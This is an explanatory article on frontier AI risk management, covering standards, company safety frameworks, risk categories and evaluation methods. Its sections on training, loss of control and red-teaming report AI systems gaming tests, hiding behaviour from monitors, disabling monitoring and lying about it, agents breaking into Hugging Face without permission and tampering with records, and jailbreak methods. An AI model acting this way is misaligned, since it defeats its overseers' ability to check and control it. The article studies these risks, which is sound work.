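# Managing the risks of frontier AI, and why experts call for institutions to govern it

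## What risk management is, and what is different about frontier AI

Risk management means finding what could go wrong with a product or activity, judging how likely and how bad it would be, reducing the risk to an acceptable level, and checking that it stays there. Airlines, nuclear operators and makers of medical devices have done this for decades, under written standards and regulators who can stop them. Since 2023, governments, companies and researchers have tried to do the same for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time.

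The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts, such as writing software, producing images and answering expert-level science questions. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given time, so the group changes as better models arrive. Some researchers also include danger in the definition. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier AI as highly capable AI that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. This definition is awkward for risk management because it is hard to tell whether a model belongs in the group before someone has tested it for danger.

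A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as high voltage or a model's ability to help write attack software. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so the same hazard can carry a large risk or a small one. A bare cable is a greater risk in a playground than behind a locked door. The door is a safeguard, a measure that lowers the probability or severity of harm (the standards usually call it a "control"). Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. It is rarely zero, and much of the argument about frontier AI is over how much of it people should have to accept and who gets to decide.

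### Two definitions of risk

Standards bodies define risk differently. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" in *Risk management* (2022), a vocabulary that accompanies its general standard, ISO 31000. The effect may be good or bad, and the vocabulary covers the risks that organisations face. ISO chose broad terms because organisations increasingly use the same process to manage both opportunities and threats.

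ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk more narrowly, as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote the guide for people who put safety provisions into standards. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, uses the same wording. The revised guide, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), puts more weight on reducing risk.

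Suppose a company is about to release a model that could help criminals break into a hospital's computers. Under the ISO 31000 definition, the company asks how the release might affect its own objectives. A lawsuit counts against the release, new revenue counts in favour, and harm to patients counts only so far as the company has made their safety one of its objectives. Under the Guide 51 definition, the company estimates the harm to the patients, whoever profits. The choice of definition also affects what counts as dealing with a risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that "risk treatment" in ISO 31000 includes transferring a risk or simply accepting it, so the company could treat the risk by buying insurance, which would not make patients any safer. For that reason, Ziosi and colleagues take the order of the stages from ISO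 31000 but give priority to Guide 51 for the content, which seems right for public safety.

The two approaches can use the same arithmetic, though they differ in whose losses they count. *Risk*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), includes ISO's notes to its definition, including one that risk is often expressed as a combination of consequences and their likelihood.

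### The stages, and an aviation example

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) draws on a 2005 review to list five steps that most industries share: planning, identification, analysis, treatment, and control and monitoring. Ziosi and colleagues divide the process slightly differently, into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. A hypothetical new airliner with three airspeed sensors that can ice over at altitude shows how their stages fit together.

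In planning, the manufacturer sets down what the aircraft is for, where it will fly, who will be on board and how much risk is acceptable. It has little choice about the acceptable risk, since the US regulator already limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to fewer than one in a billion flight hours. In identification, the manufacturer searches for hazards. In one established method, engineers examine a system using guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less". For airspeed, these words prompt them to consider a missing reading, one that is too high and one that is too low.

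Analysis turns the list into estimates. Engineers can work backwards from a crash to its possible causes (a fault tree) or forwards from a blocked sensor to what may follow (an event tree). Suppose the aircraft needs at least one of its three sensors to land safely, and each sensor has a one in a thousand chance of failing in any flight hour. If the sensors fail independently, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion, right at the limit. But ice can block all three together. If it causes one failure in ten this way, the chance of losing all three rises to about one in ten thousand, which is 100,000 times the limit.

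In evaluation, the engineers compare that figure with the limit, and this design fails. They then move to mitigation. Guide 51 puts an inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for the user last, because devices can fail and people may not follow instructions. The engineers would therefore try a sensor shape that gathers no ice before adding a heater, and would turn to a page in the pilots' manual last. They then analyze the risk again, and repeat the process until the residual risk is acceptable.

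The work continues after the aircraft starts carrying passengers, as crews report faults. If an aircraft crashes, independent investigators recover the recorders and may find, for instance, that the heaters could not cope with a kind of ice that nobody had tested. The regulator can then order a change to the whole fleet, and the next design team starts with a longer list of hazards.

Someone has to be responsible for each of these decisions, check them, and be told when they go wrong, so governance is part of every stage. Bengio and colleagues put it at the centre of the cycle. Campos and colleagues make it a separate component for AI because, they argue, regulation is lacking and practice is still new.

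### What does not carry over

A frontier model's uses are harder to define than those of an airliner, which carries people and goods between airports. A hospital, a bank and a teenager may all use the same model, while other firms adapt it and build it into products that its developer has never seen. Safety work normally starts from a system's intended use and draws a boundary around the system. Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on where to draw that boundary when one company's model is part of another's service. Bengio and colleagues warn that a flaw in one widely used model can reach every application that depends on it.

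The record of AI failures is also thin. In the sensor example, the one-in-a-thousand figure would come from tests and years of flying. Public databases record AI incidents, but many depend on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that these may capture the events that drew the most attention rather than the most likely or the most severe. The safeguards are new too, and some have no sustained record of real-world use, which makes it hard to estimate how often they fail and therefore how much residual risk there is.

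Abilities can also appear unexpectedly. A developer may train a model to predict the next word, hoping for a helpful product, and find out afterwards what else it has learned. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge from training, and that researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Some unexpected abilities come to light even later. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can take in very long documents. A risk assessor might have assumed that a model could help with biological weapons only through what it had learned in training, but such a model can get the missing knowledge from material that a user supplies.

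Unlike a natural hazard such as ice on an aircraft, people who want to misuse a model study its safeguards. They try one wording after another, and simply putting a harmful request into the past tense has got round safety training. *The Notion of Security Risk* argues that probability, and with it the usual safety definition of risk, does not belong in security. The argument has some merit, because an attacker who knows of a weakness does not exploit it at random. But defenders can still estimate how many people have the motive and the means to attack, and without probability they have no obvious way to decide which weakness to fix first.

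Harm may also occur before release. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers often use their most advanced systems inside the company first, and outsiders see little of how they decide to do so. Testing can also be dangerous, because checking for some abilities may involve prompting the model to carry out part of a dangerous task, such as a step in weapons development. Checks made only just before a public launch come too late to address these risks. Campos and colleagues want developers to finish most of the preparatory risk work before the final training run, mainly to avoid delay later, but the risk of harm before release is arguably a better reason.

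Finally, some of the harm may be irreversible. Aviation became safer partly because people learned from crashes, which only works if they are still able to learn after the first accident. Campos and colleagues cite warnings of harms ranging from cyberattacks to human extinction. Even when the harm is less severe, it can be impossible to recall a model. A regulator can ground a fleet of aircraft, but once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone may have a copy.

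Hardly any of these problems is unique to AI. Airports plan for hijackers, and drug regulators know that doctors prescribe medicines for unapproved uses. But older methods were not designed to handle all of them together.

### From Bletchley to the company frameworks

The current practice is only a few years old. In November 2023 governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, and their declaration singled out risks "at the 'frontier' of AI", including misuse and problems of control. Around the same time companies, most prominently Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, began to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their own models. Bengio and colleagues record that 16 developers signed voluntary commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish such frameworks and to adopt risk management practices throughout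 development and deployment. Campos and colleagues list the signatories as those three companies and Amazon, Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Bengio and colleagues compare twelve frameworks, ten from the original 16 signatories and two from Nvidia and the coding company Magic.

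### Open problems

The frameworks appeared quickly, and most did not start from the standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which 29 researchers published in February 2026, is the fullest account of the result. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management, listed the unsolved problems and named who should work on them. Their central finding is that emerging safety practice for frontier AI is often misaligned with established risk management and may even undermine it.

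They sort the problems into three kinds. Some reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus. For example, nobody yet knows how to permanently remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Others are cases of misalignment, where AI practice differs from the established frameworks. Developers mostly decide what is acceptable by what a model can do, while safety standards use the likelihood and severity of harm. The remaining problems are failures of implementation, where people broadly agree on what to do but do not do it. Under the frameworks, organisations should look beyond intended uses, yet most do not systematically list the ways someone could misuse their system.

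A count of the paper's list gives 39 problems:

| Stage | Misalignment with established frameworks | Shortcomings in implementation | Lack of consensus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Identification | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Analysis | 4 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Evaluation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Mitigation | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| All stages | 19 | 12 | 8 | 39 |

Only eight of the 39 problems are mainly due to missing science, and five of those concern analysis, the stage where risks are measured. Better science alone would therefore leave most of the problems unsolved. These numbers are rough, however. Ziosi and colleagues call the list illustrative and warn that a short entry for a stage may mean that researchers have barely studied it. They do not propose solutions.

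The evidence is also less one-sided than the word "misaligned" implies. A 2025 comparison by Ziosi and colleagues found faults in both the company frameworks and the standards. The frameworks often left risk undefined and their thresholds unexplained. The standards were abstract and predated frontier AI, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. Some companies had also set up channels for reporting serious incidents, which the general risk standards do not explicitly address. Bengio and colleagues agree that the frameworks do not fully match international standards, but this is not quite independent confirmation, because Malcolm Murray of the French non-profit SaferAI worked on their report, on *Open Problems* and on the framework by Campos and colleagues.

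### Company governance and public governance

Governance can mean company governance or public governance. Company governance is the set of roles, rules and checks inside a developer that decides who may accept a risk. ISO's standards make top management accountable for managing risk and a separate body responsible for overseeing how risk is managed. Public governance is the set of laws, regulators, public testing bodies and international agreements that bind or check the developer from outside.

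In the airliner example, the manufacturer designs, tests and calculates, but the regulator sets the limit on risk and outsiders investigate the crash. Campos and colleagues think regulators should, in principle, also set the tolerable level of risk for frontier AI, through democratically legitimate processes. In 2025, they knew of no AI developer that had explicitly stated its own tolerable level of risk. A year later, Bengio and colleagues described most risk management in the field as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn parts of it into law. They also found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

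## The risks that experts cite

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI by how the harm comes about. In malicious use, someone deliberately uses a system to cause harm. In a malfunction, the system does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Systemic risks arise as AI spreads through society and the economy, and they can cause harm even if every system works as intended. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

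These classes overlap. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, a cyberattack that nobody had ordered. The classes also leave out some risks. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, while the 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier.

The evidence is much stronger for some risks than for others. Fraud with cloned voices has already cost people money. The evidence on biological weapons comes mostly from laboratories and tests, and the most extreme outcomes are supported only by forecasts. A worrying test result may never lead to harm, but when an ability is only a year old, the lack of harm so far is weak evidence that it is safe.

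### Cyberattacks and fraud

To break into a company's network, an attacker has to choose a target, find a weakness in its software, write code that exploits the weakness, and keep access long enough to steal or destroy something. AI models can help at several of these stages and are particularly good at finding weaknesses and writing code. Criminal markets already sell AI tools to people who lack the skill to build their own.

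In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its models in an espionage campaign. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that the attackers automated 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion and stepped in only at critical decisions. According to *Yoshua Bengio*, a February 2026 interview in Transformer, the attackers were allegedly a Chinese state-sponsored group and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At that time nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish without human help. The July 2026 breach came much closer, since no person was directing it.

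AI systems already achieved strong but uneven results in controlled cybersecurity tests in 2025. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one system found 77% of the weaknesses the organisers had planted in real software. Another system finished in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved none of the challenges in a professional one.

It is still unclear how much AI has added to the total harm from cyberattacks. Identity-based attacks, such as those that use stolen passwords, rose by 32% in the first half of 2025. AI may be part of the reason, but so may better detection. Defenders benefit from the same AI abilities. Google's Big Sleep agent, for example, found a serious flaw in a widely used database engine. However, attackers can use whatever works, while a hospital needs to know that a security tool is reliable before installing it, and there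 are no standard methods for checking this.

Criminals use AI to clone voices or fake videos that persuade people to send them money, and have tricked company executives into transferring millions. In one study, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. People also use AI for sexual abuse. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Bengio and colleagues consider these harms well documented but cannot say how common they are, partly because victims are often too embarrassed to report them.

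### Biological and chemical weapons

Making a biological weapon requires both knowledge and physical work. Someone has to choose a pathogen, obtain it, grow it and find a way to spread it. AI models mostly help with the knowledge, including some practical knowledge that people usually learn by working in a laboratory. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

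In 2025 several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. This precaution did not mean that the companies had found clear evidence of the danger.

Early studies of whether a model helps people more than the internet alone found little or no effect, but they were small and tested models that are now out of date. A later study found substantial help on harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has helped fund a trial with novices. More realistic tests are hard to run because they could break national security laws or the treaties against these weapons.

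Specialised biological AI tools raise a separate concern. Researchers have used a model trained on biological data to generate a heavily modified virus, although it infects bacteria, not people. In a survey of 375 such tools, only 3% had any safeguards. Chat interfaces are now making these tools usable by people without specialist training.

Experts disagree mainly about the physical work. Some think that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures will still stop most novices, while others think that good advice makes those obstacles easier to overcome. The risk also depends on whom AI helps most. If it mainly makes trained biologists faster, the number of people who could attempt an attack stays small, whereas help for novices could make that number much larger.

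### Manipulation

Manipulation means influencing people without their full awareness. It is hard to measure, so researchers usually measure persuasion instead, which may be honest. Most earlier studies compared AI with people who had no special skill at persuading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first posted in June 2026, compared it with experts. The study is by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

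The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, chatted by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether they had talked to an AI model or a person. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in opinion with that of a control group, who chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

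The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. All but the ordinary participants competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, voted on the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI models still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion compared with control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
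|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a 1,154-person tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. Compared only with AI in the same experiment, they trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 points after it.

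Speed seems to explain most of the advantage. The AI models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with the change in opinion, and whether the claims were true seemed to matter little. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

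The fourth experiment tested whether AI could change what people did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations.

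These results are strong evidence that AI can persuade people, but weaker evidence that this is dangerous. The participants were paid to talk to a stranger for 15 minutes, and a political campaign would struggle to get that much attention from voters. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence that manipulation with AI was widespread or especially effective in the real world. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If repeated conversations renew the effect, which nobody has yet tested, its fading would matter much less.

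### Unreliable agents and badly specified goals

Ordinary mistakes by AI have already caused harm. Lawyers have filed briefs that cited court cases a model had invented, and in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Someone can catch such a mistake by reading the answer before acting on it. An AI agent, which can run code, send messages or make purchases with little supervision, may act before anyone can check. When several agents work together, one may build on another's error, and agents based on the same model may all fail in the same way. There is still little evidence of such group failures in everyday use.

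Some unwanted behaviour comes from training. Developers cannot write down everything they want from a model, so they reward something they can measure. Suppose a developer wants a model to repair software and rewards it whenever the program passes a set of tests. Real repairs pass 60% of the time, but changing the tests to accept anything works every time. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward. Once the model happens to change the tests, it will do so more and more, leaving the software broken, even if it has no wish to deceive.

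Researchers use the term "goal misspecification" for cases where the measured goal is a poor substitute for the intended one. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that the models' answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

Even when developers choose a goal well, an AI can learn a different one if its training examples are too narrow. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward, so nothing had taught the agent the difference.

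Penalising a model during training whenever a monitor detects bad behaviour can teach the model to avoid detection, because hiding the behaviour may earn as much reward as stopping it.

### Loss of control

Misaligned AI systems, which act against their developers' or users' intentions, would be much more dangerous if people could not stop them. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They write that the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an environment that gives them the opportunity, such as one with access to cloud computers.

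In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably copy themselves to new machines, which would require steps such as passing identity checks. Laboratory experiments did show early signs. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of their actions. But such instructions make the experiments artificial, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

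In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were supposed to complete separate cybersecurity tests, but they coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own records. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly reported in September that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

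The panel defines loss of control more broadly, as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The July incident was at least a partial loss of control by that standard, but not by the definition of Bengio and colleagues, because people did stop the agents. The incident is also stronger evidence about agents assigned to hacking than about others, such as customer service agents. Still, it weakens the case that such behaviour happens only in contrived experiments.

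### Work and human autonomy

The effect of AI on jobs depends partly on demand. If AI lets each worker produce 25% more and customers buy 25% more, a firm needs as many workers as before. If customers buy no more, it needs 20% fewer. By one estimate, AI could do or assist with tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. That estimate includes jobs in which AI would help workers as well as those in which it would replace them, so it is not a forecast of unemployment.

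National studies from the United States and Denmark found no effect on overall employment, but some groups have already lost work. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one freelance platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Other research found that demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%. Several studies found that employment fell among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, while it held steady or rose among older workers in the same jobs.

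Economists disagree about AI's long-term effects on jobs and wages mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. If people can still do some work better or more cheaply, new jobs will probably appear, as they did after earlier waves of automation, though often after a painful adjustment. If AI can do nearly everything more cheaply, wages and employment could fall a long way. Current employment figures cannot resolve the disagreement because they reflect the effects of much less capable systems.

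AI may also weaken people's autonomy, meaning their ability to form their own judgements and act on them. In one clinical study, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. Both results suggest that people may become worse at checking AI while relying on it more, though neither shows lasting damage.

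Some people also become emotionally dependent on chatbots. OpenAI found signs of heightened attachment in about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, or roughly a million people. Some studies link heavy use of companion chatbots to loneliness, though lonely people may simply use them more. Other studies find that these chatbots relieve loneliness.

### Concentration of power

Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, considers concentration of power a major threat, although the report has no separate section on it. In September he raised it with the UN Security Council, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He had earlier told Transformer that AI could help companies preserve monopolies and politicians tighten their hold on power, and that these problems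 received too little attention.

A government that wants to act illegally has always needed many people to cooperate, including officials and soldiers who may refuse. If AI does more of these people's work, fewer of them can stop the government by refusing. Companies could gain influence less visibly. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever controls a persuasive model can decide which positions it argues for, even if everyone has equal access to it. Researchers have also trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, so a small group might be able to secretly influence a system that many others rely on.

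Most of this is still a forecast. Persuasive AI might also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the greatest danger was "asymmetry" between those who have powerful AI and those who do not, and he called for more open-source AI. Wider access would spread power more evenly, but it would also give attackers models that no developer can monitor or recall.

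### Automated AI research

AI could also speed up the research that produces better AI, and so make all these risks arrive sooner. The fullest recent account is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

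In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the wider term "recursive self-improvement", which includes cases where the gains soon taper off. Chan and colleagues focus on software, because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years.

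AI has already begun to automate part of AI development. Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. By the company's own measure, AI did 26% of its research and development work with at most broad human oversight in August 2026, up from 1% in March. However, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Chan and colleagues think the gains are still too small to set off an intelligence explosion, but are probably approaching that level.

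Whether progress would accelerate depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Economists summarise this in a number called the returns to research effort, r. In a simplified version, each doubling of all the research work ever done produces r doublings in the efficiency of AI software. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed supply of computers. More efficient software then means a larger research workforce, which grows by a factor of 2^r. The next doubling of total research takes twice as much work, so the time it needs changes by this factor:

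2 / 2^r = 2^(1 − r)

If r is 1, every doubling takes as long as the last. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the one before, so progress slows down. If r is 1.5, each takes about 29% less time, so progress keeps accelerating.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They stress that the estimates rest on limited data and simple models.

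Other obstacles would probably limit how much AI could speed up AI research. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on computers, and nobody yet knows whether those experiments have to grow in step with the largest models. If they do, the available data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Training a leading model can also take three months or more. Some research tasks may remain hard to automate. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, one task after another, research could go at most ten times faster, however quickly AI did the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly uses a formal model to argue that the tasks AI cannot do eventually limit the gains from making it more efficient, so AI also has to learn to do more of those tasks. There is still no agreed way to measure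 how much AI research has been automated.

An explosion would worsen the other risks mainly by leaving less time to respond. In cybersecurity, defenders might keep up, because AI can speed up both attack and defence. Keeping up would be harder in biology. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to patients one by one. Labour markets would also have less time to adjust.

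Oversight could suffer too. As people do less of the research, they lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them, and a misaligned system could influence the training of its successors. Finally, a state or company could turn a small lead into a decisive one, and rivals might act first because they fear this.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that all this is uncertain. AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Physical experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow new technologies, and AI might also speed up safety research. Some of the authors are company researchers, who know the work first-hand but also have an interest in their employers' products seeming powerful. Independent figures are therefore desirable, though this conflict of interest does not make the argument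 wrong.

### Why experts disagree

Some experts believe advanced AI could lead to human extinction, and others find this implausible. Bengio and colleagues report that opinion on loss of control varies greatly, but they give no probability. The size of the disagreement matters because if one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and another at 0.01%, their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a thousand, even if they agree on how bad it would be.

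Some sceptics doubt that AI will ever be able to escape human control. Current systems still make basic mistakes, and success in tests often fails to carry over to real work. This argument is harder to defend now that agents have got better at long tasks and, in July, broke into a real company's network. But the agents did not gain permanent control of anything, and breaking into a network is much easier than resisting everyone who tries to shut a system down.

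Other sceptics expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The July incident offers some support to both sides, since people stopped the agents, but only after the break-in. Future systems may be harder to monitor. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

Some also object to how people describe the risks. Delangue, whose company was the victim in July, told the Security Council that anthropomorphic language and science-fiction imagery feed public fear and should not drive decisions. His criticism of the language is reasonable, since a badly chosen reward can produce harmful behaviour without any human-like motive. But that also means the risk remains when people stop using human-like language.

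The number of warnings can also make agreement look wider than it is. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and co-wrote the paper on automated research with 21 others, several of whom also worked on the *Report*. The UN panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable.

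## How risks are found and measured

Testers start from lists of known risks and work out how each one could lead to harm. They attack the model to find weaknesses, measure what it can do and what it tends to do, and monitor it after release. Each method misses something, and the gaps matter most for the newest models, which nobody has used for long.

### Lists and threat models

Researchers compile lists of known risks, called taxonomies, from past incidents, published studies, and conversations with experts and people the technology may affect. Teams can then check every new model for each listed risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A list takes little effort and keeps a team from forgetting obvious risks, but it doesn't show how likely each harm is, and it contains only what somebody has already thought of. Cyberattacks were a standard heading well before July 2026, but most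 people pictured a criminal using a model, not agents breaking into a company during a test.

Threat modelling sets out the sequence of events by which a hazard could lead to harm. An analyst asks who or what could cause the harm, what would have to happen at each step, and where an AI model would make a difference. Testers use the resulting risk model to decide which abilities to look for. Some analysts also assign a probability to each step so that they can compare the risk with a limit.

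METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, or by copying itself to other machines and continuing to run there without permission. A model would need to work alone for a long time to do either, so METR estimated the length of software task that this model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR judged the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessor.

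That judgement is only as good as the threat model behind it. The analyst may overlook a route to harm or misjudge which step is hardest. For example, a threat model for biological weapons will look very different if the analyst thinks the main obstacle is laboratory skill rather than knowledge.

### Red-teaming

In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack a model as an adversary would. They need access to the model, time and relevant skills, which may be in hacking, virology or just persistent persuasion. They have no fixed set of questions, so they can follow up anything odd and find risks nobody anticipated. They produce examples of failure, such as a prompt that bypasses a safeguard.

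The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its red team takes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Needing a few hours of expert work will deter a casual user but probably not a determined group, and once someone publishes a jailbreak, others only have to copy it.

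A red team can miss risks that exist. Its results depend on who is on the team, what instructions and tools they have, and how many rounds they play. Luck also matters, as when AISI misconfigured a hacking task so that no model could solve it. One model responded by running code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. Nobody had designed a test for that behaviour, but a security alert revealed it. AISI thinks the attempt might have worked against a less secure system, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

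### Capability evaluations and elicitation

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. Testers give the model tasks, tools and a budget, then score how well it does. The cheapest evaluations use written questions to test what a model knows. Others require the model to act, for instance by breaking into a practice computer. Uplift studies measure how much better people do with the model than without it. This is the most relevant measure for misuse, but the studies are slow and expensive.

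All of these scores depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Testers may remove the safeguards that make a model refuse, try different instructions, or improve the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of its work. They can also let the model work for longer by raising its budget, which is usually measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

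A model's test score can depend on how many tokens it is allowed to use. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a report from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest hacking tasks on every attempt with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. The limit kept the results comparable with those of older models, but the limited score understated the model's full ability.

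A weak attempt to elicit a model's abilities can make the model seem safer than it is. A model that succeeds at a task has the ability, but a failure may be due to a lack of ability, a poor prompt, a small budget or a refusal that a real attacker could get round. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model with published weights, the model refused some hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by trying again.

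A model that fails at an attack most of the time may still be good enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. If it completes the attack in three runs out of ten, for example, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97).

### A biology trial with novices

Written tests, such as the virology test on which o3 beat most experts, suggest that models know a lot about practical biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. The trial, which the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund, is the largest public one of its kind.

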